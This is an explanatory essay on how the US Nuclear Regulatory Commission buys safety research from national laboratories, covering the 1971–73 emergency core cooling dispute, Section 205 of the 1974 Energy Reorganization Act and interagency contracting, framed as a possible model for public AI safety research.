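# National laboratories as contracted research arms for nuclear safety regulators, and as a model for public AI safety research

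## The regulator, the laboratories and the contractors who run them

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed and inspected the country's civilian nuclear reactors since 1975. It has no large laboratory of its own, and it pays national laboratories, chiefly Idaho, Sandia and Oak Ridge, for most of the experiments and much of the computer modelling behind its safety decisions. Those laboratories belong to the US Department of Energy, and companies and universities run them under contract. Some of the people now looking for a public institution to host research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety have proposed the same laboratories.

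### What the NRC has to judge

The NRC is best known for regulating power reactors. Its *Operating Reactors* lists 94, while Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* gives 95 because it includes Palisades, a Michigan plant that returned to operational status in 2025 but had yet to restart. The NRC also licenses about 30 research and test reactors, most of them at universities. Its 2024–2025 figures list nine plants that process nuclear fuel and more than 2,000 licences for radioactive materials in medicine, industry and teaching. Another 39 states administer about 15,000 more materials licences under agreements with the NRC. The NRC also regulates transport, waste storage and the dismantling of old plants. A power reactor's first licence lasts 40 years, and the NRC may renew it for 20 years at a time, so a single safety judgement can stand for decades.

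That judgement is hard because the worst accidents hardly ever happen. Fuel has melted on a large scale in a US commercial plant once, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Engineers designed the emergency cooling systems of most American reactors around a sudden break in one of the largest cooling-water pipes, which has never happened at a commercial plant.

A regulator can learn little about the risk of severe accidents by waiting for them to happen. The NRC's benchmark for severe damage to a reactor's core (the part that holds the fuel) is one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year. Across 94 reactors, that comes to 0.0094 accidents a year, or about one a century. If accidents are independent and occur at a constant rate, the chance of 20 years without one is about 83% at the benchmark risk and about 57% at three times that risk. Twenty years without an accident would therefore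 be only weak evidence that the fleet meets the benchmark. Experience at one plant also does not fully apply to others, because the 94 reactors have some 80 different designs, according to an NRC summary from about 2020.

So the NRC has to judge from other evidence. Researchers test components and scale models under accident conditions, and they write computer programs, called safety codes, that use the results to calculate how a full-size plant would behave. The company that wants the licence does this first and submits its own analysis, and the NRC must then decide whether to believe it. According to the NRC's *Research Activities*, the agency sponsors research to fill gaps in its knowledge, to better characterise safety margins and to confirm regulatory decisions.

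### Who owns a national laboratory, and who works there

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories. Several began as wartime sites of the Manhattan Project, the Army's programme to build the atomic bomb, and the way the government runs them also dates from then. According to *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983), the Army hired private corporations to operate its plants and laboratories. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took them over on 1 January 1947 and kept the practice in peacetime, though the government had previously used it only in national emergencies.

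Two labels describe the result, and writers often use them as if they meant the same thing.

At a *government-owned, contractor-operated* laboratory, the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and the staff work for a company or university that runs the place under contract. The Energy Department usually uses a "management and operating contract". The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, defines this as an agreement under which the government has someone else operate, maintain or support, on its behalf, a research, production or testing establishment that the government owns or controls. The establishment must also work wholly or mainly on major programmes of the contracting agency, which matters for the NRC because at a national laboratory that agency is the Energy Department.

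A *federally funded research centre* (FFRDC) is a privately run body with a long-term agreement to do research for a federal agency, its sponsor. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, it must meet a special long-term need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. It gets access to government and supplier data, including proprietary data, beyond what a normal contractor would see. In return, it must act objectively and independently in the public interest, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, and be free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other work or relationships that could keep it from giving impartial advice. It may not use its privileged position to compete with private firms. It may work for other agencies, but only where the private sector does not otherwise offer the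 work.

Sixteen of the 17 laboratories are both federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) and government-owned, contractor-operated. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, whose staff are federal employees. Outside the Energy Department, an FFRDC need not be government-owned. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020), treats FFRDCs as a type of government-owned, contractor-operated centre, but the Regulation does not require the government to own the buildings. The NRC sponsors only one FFRDC, the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, which is part of the Southwest Research Institute, a private non-profit organisation in San Antonio. When the NRC places work at Sandia or Idaho, it uses a centre sponsored by the Energy Department.

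At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, for example, the Energy Department owns the site and is the sponsor. UT-Battelle, a company owned jointly by the University of Tennessee and the non-profit Battelle Memorial Institute, holds the operating contract and employs the staff. Under the Regulation, the NRC is a "nonsponsor", an organisation that pays for specific work but is not a party to the sponsoring agreement. An Oak Ridge engineer who checks a calculation for the NRC is therefore a UT-Battelle employee working in an Energy Department building with NRC funding. The NRC can stop buying work from the laboratory, but it cannot choose the operator and does not set the laboratory's long-term direction.

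The NRC is also a small customer. The Energy Department spent $8.5 billion on its FFRDCs in 2019, or 58% of its total research and development spending, according to the Congressional Research Service. An older NRC report puts the entire annual budget of the NRC's research office at about $70 million. That is less than 1% of the Energy Department figure, though the two figures come from different years and some of the NRC's money is spent outside the laboratories.

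The usual reason for using contractors is that federal rules on pay and hiring mostly do not bind them, so a laboratory can recruit specialists whom a government office would struggle to attract. Long contracts help to keep those specialists. An agreement runs for up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it after a review; the Congressional Research Service notes that Pacific Northwest, another of the laboratories, had been under the same contract since 1964. The arrangement is also supposed to keep some distance between the scientists and the department that pays them, but its record there is weaker. In *Interim Report*, the first findings of a commission that Congress had set up to review the laboratories, Cohon, Glauthier and colleagues (2015) described a "broken trust" between the Energy Department and its laboratories, with the department controlling individual transactions far more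 closely than the FFRDC model intends. They also found that reports over the previous 40 years had made much the same complaint, mostly without effect. Other federal agencies that bought work from the laboratories told the commission that they were very satisfied with its quality, though many thought it expensive.

### What Idaho, Sandia and Oak Ridge are good at

Each of the three laboratories worked in other fields before reactor safety, and the capabilities it built there still shape its work for the NRC.

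The AEC opened a testing station in the Idaho desert in 1949 for reactors that might go wrong, and over the following decades it and its successors built more than fifty reactors there. Buck records that on 20 December 1951 a team from Argonne, the Illinois laboratory that led the AEC's reactor development, produced a token amount of electricity from an experimental reactor at the site. Idaho was remote and had space and reactor operators, so it became the centre for work on how water, steam and fuel behave when a reactor loses its coolant.

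Sandia, near Albuquerque, New Mexico, developed as part of the network that engineered nuclear weapons. Its staff understood extreme heat and pressure and knew how to estimate the odds that a complicated system will fail. For the NRC they have mostly studied severe accidents, in which the fuel melts: how the melt erodes the concrete beneath it, whether the containment building holds, how much radioactive material escapes, and how likely such an accident is.

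Oak Ridge was called Clinton Laboratories during the war. By Buck's account, after 1948 it became a regional centre for chemistry, physics, metallurgy and biology, and the country's largest supplier of radioisotopes. Its strengths for a regulator are therefore in materials and nuclear physics. Its researchers study how years of radiation make reactor vessel steel brittle, and how to calculate whether a chain reaction could start in a cask of spent fuel.

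The specialities overlap, and other laboratories, including Argonne and Pacific Northwest, also work for the NRC. Cohon and colleagues thought most of the duplication within the system was deliberate and useful. But because the laboratories specialise, the NRC may find only one or two groups in the country with the equipment and experience to study a given question, and those groups may already be working on it for the Energy Department.

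### Kinds of work: confirming, developing, assisting

Whether such an overlap matters depends on the kind of work. Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell reactor fuel with new cladding, the metal tube around the uranium.

*Development* is inventing the alloy and improving it until it performs as specified. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Research and Development Contracting* (2025) defines it as the systematic use of scientific and technical knowledge to design, develop, test or evaluate a potential new product so that it meets set performance requirements. The manufacturer does this work, or the Energy Department pays for it, because promoting nuclear power is part of its job.

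If the NRC then pays a laboratory to heat samples of the tube in steam and find out when they burst, it is doing *confirmatory research*, which means checking the safety claims of those it licenses. The test may look just like one the manufacturer ran, but it differs in who chose the conditions, who sees the raw data, and who would be embarrassed by a bad result.

When an NRC reviewer asks a laboratory specialist to recalculate a table in a manufacturer's application, the work is *technical assistance*, meaning help with a particular licensing review. The result informs one decision, whereas research should produce data or a method that the agency can use again.

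The NRC doesn't always distinguish clearly between technical assistance and confirmatory research. Its list of actions exempt from environmental review, reproduced on the federal CE Explorer's *Categorical Exclusion* page, names them as separate things to buy. But the NRC's *Call for Anticipatory Research Projects*, a 2003 request for ideas, describes confirmatory research as help with licensing issues that are before the agency now or soon will be, which comes close to assistance. The call also describes *anticipatory research*, which addresses questions that may become regulatory problems later, because if the NRC waits for a problem to arise, it may be too late to get the data. The NRC thought some earlier anticipatory research had proved useful, including methods for calculating the probability of accidents, studies of how much radioactivity a severe accident would release, and research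 on how plant components age.

The needs of the agency's own reviewers have tended to determine most of the research. According to the report that gave the $70 million budget, the needs of the regulatory offices drove two-thirds of the research office's activities and the Commission's mandates drove the other third. Only a small amount was long-term work on subjects that might matter in five to ten years.

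The law gives the NRC some role in development as well as confirmation. A provision that Congress added in 1977, now in the U.S. Code, requires it to draw up a long-term plan for projects to develop new or improved safety systems for nuclear plants. The broad division of labour has still held, with the Energy Department and industry doing the development and the NRC doing the checking. The laboratories do both kinds of work.

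### From one agency to two

These responsibilities were not divided between agencies until 1975. The first Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put the laboratories, the weapons plants and all reactors under the AEC. A second Act, in 1954, let private companies own reactors and, according to NRC's *History*, gave the AEC the job of both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. Congress ended this double role, which critics had come to see as a conflict of interest, with the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*. The regulators became the NRC, and the laboratories went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which the Energy Department absorbed in 1977.

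| Period | Regulator of civilian reactors | Owner of the laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1954 | None needed: all reactors belonged to the government | AEC |
| 1954–January 1975 | AEC | AEC |
| January 1975–1977 | NRC | Energy Research and Development Administration |
| Since October 1977 | NRC | Energy Department |

Section 205 of the 1974 Act created an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research (the Office of Research) inside the NRC, and the commissioners appoint its director. The office can do research itself or contract for it. Other federal agencies must, so far as they reasonably can, supply research services to the NRC "on a reimbursable basis". In practice, the NRC pays the Energy Department for laboratory work under agreements between the two agencies.

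That structure is still in place, but in 2026 the NRC began its largest reorganisation since 1987. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, explains in *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026) that the Office of Research survives because it exists by statute and only Congress can abolish it. The NRC says it will "right-size" the research programme and draw on related work by the Energy Department's laboratories.

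This history raises two questions. The first is whether the arrangement gave the NRC independent knowledge, meaning knowledge it could trust even when a licensee or the Energy Department would have preferred a different answer. The best evidence would come from comparing cases in which the NRC acted on laboratory results that contradicted a company's claims with cases in which the laboratory's other ties interfered. The second question is whether the same arrangement would serve a public body that had to judge frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, whose developers have most of the data, computers and experts.

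## What independence meant: the core-cooling dispute and the 1974 law

People have meant three things by the independence of the NRC's knowledge. A regulator can be independent of the companies it licenses, so that it need not take their word for how a reactor behaves. It can be independent of the agency that promotes the technology, so that nobody with a development programme to protect can overrule it. It can also have the people, equipment and money to run tests that nobody else wants to run. A regulator can have any one of these without the others. In the last years of the AEC, its regulatory staff had some distance from the companies, much less from the promoters, and hardly any means of running their own tests. A dispute about emergency cooling exposed this shortly before Congress wrote the 1974 law.

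### What emergency cooling has to do

The core of a large reactor contains about a hundred tons of uranium, in ceramic pellets stacked inside tens of thousands of thin rods. The wall of each rod, called the cladding, is made of a zirconium alloy. Water under high pressure flows between the rods and carries away their heat, keeping the cladding at about 600°F (315°C).

If one of the main cooling pipes breaks, the pressure falls, much of the water flashes to steam, and the mixture rushes out through the break. Engineers call this the *blowdown*. The chain reaction stops because it depends on water to slow the neutrons, but the radioactive products already in the fuel keep giving off enough heat to melt it. The emergency system therefore has to spray or flood the core with fresh water. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), which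 sides with the AEC's critics, gives the system about a minute before the cladding overheats and ruptures.

Getting water into the vessel is not enough if the core has already lost its shape. Walker (1992) explains why in *Containing the Atom*, a history that the NRC sponsored but, he writes, did not try to influence. Hot zirconium cladding reacts with steam. The reaction gives off more heat, releases hydrogen that can burn or explode, and leaves the metal brittle. The rods may also swell and close the gaps through which the water has to pass. If the brittle cladding shatters and the core collapses, water can no longer circulate through it.

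For years the AEC relied on the containment building as a backup to hold whatever escaped from a melted core. As reactors grew, its advisers began to doubt that the building would hold. In October 1966 the AEC set up a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge, which reported a year later that nobody knew enough to be certain whether it would. From then on, public safety depended heavily on emergency cooling, and there was little experimental evidence that it would work. Six of the task force's members came from industry and five from laboratories and institutes that the AEC funded. Ergen warned the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that reviewed reactor applications, that a group with this membership might write an overly optimistic report.

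### Who could order a test

The AEC's regulatory staff wanted better evidence but had no power to commission it. Milton Shaw's Division of Reactor Development and Technology, whose main job was to develop new reactors, also controlled the money for reactor safety research. The regulators pressed for a study of designs that could survive a melted core if emergency cooling failed, but Shaw's division ignored them. Peter Morris, who headed reactor licensing, complained that his staff could not even get reliable information about what the research would cost and when it would finish.

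Shaw's priority was the fast breeder, an advanced reactor that makes more fuel than it burns. Walker found that the AEC's spending on safety research for light-water reactors, the water-cooled kind that utilities were building, fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Others contributed to the decline. The budget office refused the increases that the AEC asked for, and both the commissioners and the congressional committee that oversaw them wanted the breeder quickly.

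The reactor manufacturers did not fill the gap either. In February 1968 their representatives told the advisory committee and the regulatory staff that their designs were adequately safe without further major research. They thought the AEC spent too much effort on accidents that would almost never happen, and that it should pay to answer any safety questions it raised. That may have been a reasonable commercial position, but it meant the regulators could not rely on the companies to run tests that might reveal problems with their own designs.

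### The Semiscale tests

Designers relied on computer calculations to show that emergency cooling would work. To check those calculations, engineers at the AEC's testing station in Idaho built Semiscale, a small simulator with an electrically heated mock core instead of nuclear fuel. In November and December 1970 the Idaho Nuclear Corporation, which then managed the work under contract, ran four tests. Its researchers heated the core, let the cooling water escape, and then injected emergency water.

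The water did not reach the core because steam built up in the vessel and blocked its way. About 90% of the water flowed out through the break that had let out the original coolant. In February 1971 the company reported that its preliminary analysis indicated "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

It was debatable whether this result applied to a real plant, because Semiscale differed from one in important ways. Its core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. It had one loop of piping to carry coolant to and from the vessel, while commercial plants had two to four. Because Semiscale's only loop was broken, emergency water could escape easily and had no other route into the vessel. In a real reactor, some of the water might have reached the core through the unbroken loops.

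On the other hand, the engineers had not predicted the result, and they had used the same kind of calculation to conclude that emergency cooling would work in full-size plants. So although the tests gave little reason to think the real systems would fail, they removed much of the basis for confidence in them. One scientist who worked on the tests told a reporter that he and his colleagues felt fairly sure they could flood a core, but "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have". *1968 Semiscale Blowdown Tests*, a short account by the station's successor, Idaho National Laboratory, records that engineers afterwards revised the assumed margins downward. They continued to use Semiscale until 1986. Emergency cooling did work in the larger Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor that followed at Idaho, as Time magazine reported, though critics complained that the reactor had less than 2% of a commercial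 plant's output.

In early 1971 Stephen Hanauer, who led a regulatory task force on the problem, asked Shaw's division about running more tests. He learned that the crew had dismantled the apparatus to build a better version and that there was no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve researchers on the supporting work at Idaho were due to lose their jobs. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, appealed to the budget office and got an extra $2 million, but Shaw's superior thought the programme needed $30 million to $40 million more.

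Oak Ridge was also producing awkward results. In early 1971, its scientists studying how fuel rods fail reported that cladding might swell by more than 100%, while industry experiments had put the maximum at 60%. Manufacturers held that cladding would survive if it stayed below 2700°F (1480°C). The Oak Ridge group found significant embrittlement after two minutes at 2500°F (1370°C) and after 35 minutes at 1950°F (1065°C).

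According to Primack and von Hippel, the AEC cancelled funding for these experiments in June 1971, soon after the troublesome results began to appear. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, wrote that he and his colleagues were "astounded". The AEC was also cutting other light-water research, so the timing does not prove that it wanted to suppress the findings. But the people who decided whether to keep collecting evidence also ran the programme it embarrassed.

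### The interim criteria

The AEC's regulatory side tried at first to keep the Semiscale results quiet. Harold Price, the director of regulation, wanted no public discussion until Hanauer's group had reported. That became impossible after two members of the congressional oversight committee heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. In May 1971 the *Washington Post* reported it on its front page.

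The AEC announced interim criteria for emergency cooling on 19 June and formally published them ten days later. A company now had to show by calculation that in a loss-of-coolant accident the cladding would stay below 2300°F (1260°C), that no more than 1% of it would react with water or steam, and that the system would cool the cladding before it became brittle. The company also had to assume that all the emergency water injected during the blowdown would miss the core, as it had at Semiscale. The policy statement cited the Semiscale tests as one reason for the criteria, as quoted in a court opinion reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter (1975).

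The laboratory work changed the rules within months, but how much it changed them is less clear. Primack and von Hippel call the criteria "remarkably convenient" for the industry, since every reactor already running or awaiting a licence could satisfy them. Walker, however, mentions estimates that some plants would have to cut their power, by 7% or 8% at two Florida reactors and by 2% at two others. He thinks the staff sincerely regarded the criteria as cautious, but that the AEC issued them so fast mainly for political reasons. More than fifty plants were waiting for construction permits or licences, and Congress was about to hold hearings on delays.

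The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards generally approved of the criteria, but only as a stopgap. In January 1972 the committee (1972) wrote that the AEC should review each plant individually to see how far it met them. By then the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had published two attacks on the AEC's position. A board considering a licence for the Indian Point 2 plant in New York had also said it lacked the information to grant one. The AEC called a national hearing to avoid arguing the matter again at every plant.

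### What the laboratory researchers said in public

The hearing opened in January 1972 in Maryland and ran into the summer of 1973. By the spring of that year it had taken 122 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973). A coalition of environmental groups had more than 50 of those days to question other parties' witnesses. Its main technical questioner was Daniel Ford, a young economist from the Union of Concerned Scientists with no training in physics.

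The AEC staff called five witnesses from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet Nuclear, the company that by then held the safety research contract at Idaho. P. L. Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist whose fuel-rod experiments had lost their funding, had submitted mild written testimony. Under questioning he sharply criticised the interim criteria, and when the coalition's lawyer asked who else shared his doubts, he read out the names of 28 people at the AEC's laboratories and headquarters, including Cottrell. The coalition then put into the record a letter Cottrell had sent to the AEC in December 1971, in which he wrote that he and his colleagues were not certain the criteria gave the "reasonable assurance" of safety that the AEC claimed for them. One of Cottrell's superiors had asked the AEC to return the letter, saying it was a draft, but Cottrell testified that it was not.

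J. Curtis Haire, who managed Aerojet's nuclear safety programme in Idaho, said that Shaw's office reviewed the company's reports before publication and had made it remove virtually all discussion of what the Semiscale failure meant for emergency cooling in real plants. Asked whether this was censorship, Shaw more or less accepted the word, but argued that reports by people working for the AEC should contain facts and not speculation. Haire said Shaw's division wanted to avoid having to answer questions from the public and was not disputing the technical judgements. He described the effect as "an inhibition of free and open discussion".

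Haire later lost his post and moved to a job in "program development". Aerojet denied that this was a reprisal, but its president had warned that the company could not guarantee the position of an employee whose comments soured relations with the customer. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, could protect employees whom Shaw disliked only by moving them to parts of the laboratory outside Shaw's control. Idaho National Laboratory's published history describes layoffs at the site in these years and angry letters from its scientists to Idaho's members of Congress.

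Weinberg also raised broader concerns with James Schlesinger, who had succeeded Seaborg. He wrote that his staff would testify fully and honestly, and that he had a "basic distrust of very elaborate calculations" that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments. He also objected that the AEC had asked the laboratories to help with its testimony after leaving them out of the drafting of the criteria. Laboratory staff had run the heating experiments on fuel rods, but the regulators had not fully consulted them when writing the rules.

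Some of the harshest criticism at the hearing came from inside the regulatory staff, so the dispute was not simply between the laboratories and the regulators. Morris Rosen, head of the branch that analysed how safety systems would perform, and his deputy Robert Colmar had warned the task force in June 1971 that the computer programs could not give a clear basis for licensing. At the hearing Colmar called the interim criteria "a triumph of hope over reason". By then Rosen had lost his post and become an adviser, a change he said he had to consider a promotion, and Colmar had asked for a transfer.

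The two sides also disagreed about how open the process was. The AEC staff wrote that the agency had chosen to release internal memoranda, going far beyond what the law required. Primack and von Hippel say that the AEC released them after the coalition threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and that other papers arrived in unmarked envelopes. On either account, the public learned what laboratory researchers thought because opposing parties could cross-examine them, an outlet that the laboratories' contracts with the AEC had not provided.

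### The new limits

In April 1973 the regulatory staff proposed to lower the temperature limit and add a limit on oxidation, and the AEC adopted new criteria in December. The criteria became section 50.46 of the federal reactor regulations, which the NRC inherited.

| Calculated result of a loss-of-coolant accident | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final rule, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2300°F (1260°C) | 2200°F (1204°C) |
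| Cladding oxidised at any one point | No limit | 17% of its thickness |
| Share of all the cladding that may react with water or steam | 1% | 1% |

The temperature limit fell by only 100°F, and the oxidation limit was probably the more important change. The Oak Ridge tests had shown that cladding held at a moderate temperature for half an hour can end up as brittle as cladding held at a much higher temperature for two minutes. The amount of metal that oxidises depends on both temperature and time, so a temperature limit alone was not enough. The old 1% oxidation limit was also inadequate because it applied to the whole core, and a small hot region could oxidise badly without bringing the total near 1%.

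The staff attributed both changes to the embrittlement experiments in the hearing record. They also proposed that companies calculate explicitly where the cladding would swell and rupture, and how that would affect the flow of water. These had been Oak Ridge's main worries. Critics didn't get the general cut in reactor power that some of them wanted, or full-scale tests before further licensing. In 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down or reduce the power of 20 plants that had been relying on the interim criteria, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975) recounts. The companies still did the calculations, so a regulator needed its own data and programs to check them.

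### Section 205, clause by clause

While the AEC was finishing the rule, Congress was working on the law that would abolish the agency. Some of the same people testified before the Senate committee in charge of the bill, Weinberg on 4 December 1973 and Ford six days later.

The research section of the Energy Reorganization Act, codified at 42 USC 5845, is short enough to go through in full.

- In subsection (a) Congress created the Office of Research, whose director may report straight to the NRC's commissioners. They can remove the director at any time.
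- In subsection (b) it gave the director, besides the power to do research or contract for it, the job of recommending what research the NRC needs for licensing and related regulation.
- In subsection (c) it placed three duties on the head of the Energy Research and Development Administration, the Energy Department's predecessor, and on the head of every other federal agency. They must cooperate with the NRC in setting priorities for the research it requests. They must furnish the research services that the NRC "deems necessary and requests", in their own facilities or through contractors, on a reimbursable basis. And they must share information and give NRC staff physical access to their facilities, so that the staff can acquire expertise.
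- In subsection (d) it left the Administration in charge of the safety of its own activities.
- In subsection (e) it asked every federal agency, subject to existing law, for whatever information and research services the agency has or can reasonably acquire, again for payment.

Subsection (f), on improved safety systems, is the provision that Congress added in 1977.

Subsection (c) is the important part because it lets the NRC decide whether research is necessary, without having to persuade the laboratories' owner that the work is worth doing. That is close to a direct answer to the regulatory staff's complaints about Shaw. But because the work is "reimbursable", the NRC can have only what it can pay for. The duty to cooperate over priorities also leaves open what should happen if the NRC and the owner want the same equipment or the same few experts at the same time.

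### Did Congress want the regulator to have its own laboratories?

The clearest evidence is in part VI of the Senate Committee on Government Operations' June 1974 report on its bill. The committee wrote that the new regulator would have, for the first time, "an in-house research capability" independent of the programmes that promoted nuclear power. The rest of the passage makes it clear that the committee meant something more modest than the laboratories this phrase suggests by itself.

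The committee called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished". The division had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff and one laboratory, at New Brunswick, New Jersey, which the accompanying budget table lists under safeguards (the protection of nuclear material against theft and sabotage). The AEC's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion in total. Its office responsible for reactor safety research employed 54 people, who were managers. Outside contractors did all the research, mostly in facilities that the AEC owned.

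The committee wanted most of the 54 to move to the new regulator, but it did not propose building facilities for them or transferring any existing ones. Under the Nixon administration's original bill, the regulator would have had to rely on the development agency's personnel or on outside contractors, much as before. The committee thought this inadequate, and said that the regulator needed "its own research capability" and a staff of research managers with full access to the development agency's laboratories. "In-house" therefore referred to the people who would choose the research questions, judge the results and control the money, while the experimenters stayed where they were.

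The new regulator's anticipated operating budget for 1975 was $125.4 million. Of that, $53 million was for an item that had not appeared in the regulatory division's 1974 budget, evidently the research programme the regulator was about to take over. About 42% of its operating money would therefore go to research, nearly all of it done by other organisations.

In October a conference committee of the two houses sent the U.S. Congress an agreed text. It kept the power to engage in research as well as contract for it, so the NRC could lawfully run experiments itself. The Senate committee described its own version as transferring all the relevant research personnel except those the budget office thought the development agency needed. The agreed text instead had the budget director choose the people necessary for research "for the purpose of confirmatory assessment". This meant the regulator's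 side had to show that it needed each person. It also associated the NRC's research with checking, a narrower purpose than the wording of section 205 requires.

Neither text bans NRC laboratories, and the parts that justify the new regulator contain no plan for any. The reasons were probably practical. The test reactors, the hot cells for handling irradiated fuel and the trained crews already existed, and duplicating them would have been expensive. Congress had also just been told that energy research was scattered across too many agencies.

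### What the law secured, and what it left to contracts

The 1974 Act secured independence from the promoter more fully than any other kind. It gave the NRC its own commissioners, research staff and budget. Shaw had been able to underfund the Oak Ridge and Idaho experiments because one division held the money for both breeder development and safety research. Under the new law, an official in his position could not stop a test that the NRC was paying for. However, the promoter kept the laboratories and still chose the companies that ran them.

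The Act did less for independence from the licensed companies. A research office that can order tests is better placed to contradict a manufacturer, and the commissioners may hold no other job. But several of the failures of 1971 happened on the regulatory side of the AEC, and separation would not have prevented them. Price and his staff kept the Semiscale results quiet partly because publicity would slow licensing, and Rosen lost his post on the regulatory staff. The NRC took over the same license applications and faced the same pressure from utilities to process them quickly.

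The 1974 law gave the NRC money, managers, a right to ask and a right of entry, but no experimenters or apparatus. The NRC had to get those through contracts, so its ability to learn something new would depend on the laboratories' willingness to keep the right teams together and on its own ability to pay for them.

Section 205 also did not address the trouble Haire had run into. He worked for a company that wanted to keep its customer happy. After 1975 the customer would be the NRC, which might have less reason than Shaw to play down bad news about reactors but would also have licences to defend. The section has no rule on whether a laboratory may publish findings its customer dislikes, or whether the company running the laboratory may also work for the firms whose reactors it tests. In 1974 Congress left such matters to the terms on which the NRC bought the work. It addressed contractors'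 conflicts of interest later, in section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act.

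## How the regulator orders and pays for laboratory work

The NRC sets those terms in Management Directive 11.7, its internal rulebook for buying work from other federal agencies and from the Energy Department's laboratories, and in *interagency agreements*, under which one federal agency pays another for work. Its agreements for laboratory work are based on the 1974 Act, including section 205, and on a memorandum of understanding that the NRC and the Energy Department signed in 1978 and revised in 1998.

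### From a question to an order

Suppose an NRC reviewer needs to know how much radioactive material a new type of reactor fuel would release if it melted. Under the July 2017 version of the directive (NRC, 2017), the reviewer's office first nominates a project manager, officially called a "contracting officer's representative". The project manager needs a federal certificate in managing contracts and enough technical knowledge to define the problem. A separate contracting officer in the NRC's purchasing division has the power to commit money.

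The project manager then has to find out who could do the work. The choices include the NRC's own staff, the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses in San Antonio, a commercial firm and a national laboratory. To choose a laboratory, the project manager must write a *source selection justification* that explains why a commercial firm will not do, on at least one of six grounds:

- The work needs unique technical skills, or a unique combination of them.
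- It needs specialised facilities or equipment.
- It depends on patents or on proprietary or secret information, and the NRC cannot rewrite the task to allow open competition.
- The laboratory has knowledge or equipment from earlier work that another supplier would need much time and effort to match.
- The work is urgent, and not because of the NRC's own poor planning.
- The work supports a capability at the laboratory that the country must keep for a national emergency.

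Unless the project manager relies on the last ground, the justification must also state that the work will not put the Energy Department in direct competition with private firms.

The project manager then drafts the *statement of work*, which sets out the tasks, reports and deadlines. The manager may first hold fact-finding sessions with the laboratory, whose staff may be the only people who know what a given test can show, but is solely responsible for the drafting. For work of $150,000 or more, the manager also estimates the cost without showing the laboratory the figure. The contracting officer asks the laboratory for a proposal, compares its price with the estimate and settles the differences. A senior committee must approve any project of $1 million or more before the contracting officer requests a proposal.

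In its proposal, the laboratory has to disclose similar work it is doing or planning for others, as well as work it has done for them, usually over the past five years. The NRC decides whether this other work creates an organizational conflict of interest. If it does, and nobody else can do the proposed work, the NRC's executive director may waive the conflict-of-interest rule.

### An agreement with Sandia

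The fuel question would probably go to Sandia, which develops MELCOR, the NRC's main safety code for accidents in which fuel melts. The NRC's *Technical Assistance in Support of Agency Programs* (2019), an interagency agreement for work at Sandia, let the NRC place orders totaling up to $60,339,374 from 18 July 2019 to 24 March 2024. The NRC committed no money on signing. It would issue separate task orders, each with its own statement of work, budget and deadline. If the NRC used the whole sum, Sandia would receive about $13 million a year.

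The wide scope allowed Sandia to help review applications for new reactors, licence renewals and waste facilities; support plant inspections; help redraft the NRC's guidance; and supply expert testimony in litigation. Sandia could not set NRC policy or make regulatory decisions.

About 18 pages of the agreement list capabilities that the NRC treats as unique to Sandia. Some are clearly rare. Sandia has a research reactor that can produce pulses of power and a canyon site for burning shipping containers. According to the agreement, it is also the only U.S. institution that can test packages for carrying radioactive material by air. But the list of "unique technical disciplines or combination of disciplines" also includes demography, land-use review and meteorology. The NRC wanted at least ten years of nuclear power experience in each discipline, which narrows the field, but probably not to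 one laboratory.

Even with the list, the project manager must justify each task order and do market research for it, and a contracting officer must approve it. The Energy Department, which owns Sandia, must also approve each order the NRC proposes. An officer of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department responsible for Sandia, reviews and approves the order, and Sandia then has 30 days to acknowledge and accept it.

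The Energy Department bills the NRC each month, through a Treasury transfer system, for costs that the laboratory has already incurred. The NRC commits money in instalments and owes nothing beyond the amount committed so far. Under a smaller agreement (NRC, 2016), Oak Ridge was to store and test about 200 NRC-sponsored computer programs and distribute them to the NRC's contractors, universities and the public. The ceiling was $990,000 over five years, but the first instalment was only $150,000, and any work beyond that was at the laboratory's "sole risk". The ceiling was $10,000 below the level at which the senior committee has to approve a project, though this may be a coincidence. Another Oak Ridge agreement, which began in September 2013, had reached its fifteenth modification by January 2018. According to the NRC's *Interagency Agreement* (2018), that modification only added funds.

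When a task order concerns a particular plant's licence, the NRC recovers the cost from the plant's owner through fees, so Sandia has to break down its monthly costs by plant. The owner does not choose the laboratory or write the statement of work.

### Who may instruct the laboratory's staff

NRC projects run under the operating company's contract with the Energy Department, and the NRC must not act as the employer of the laboratory's staff. In its directive, the NRC warns its staff against drawing up contractors' work schedules, supervising their employees or using them interchangeably with government staff.

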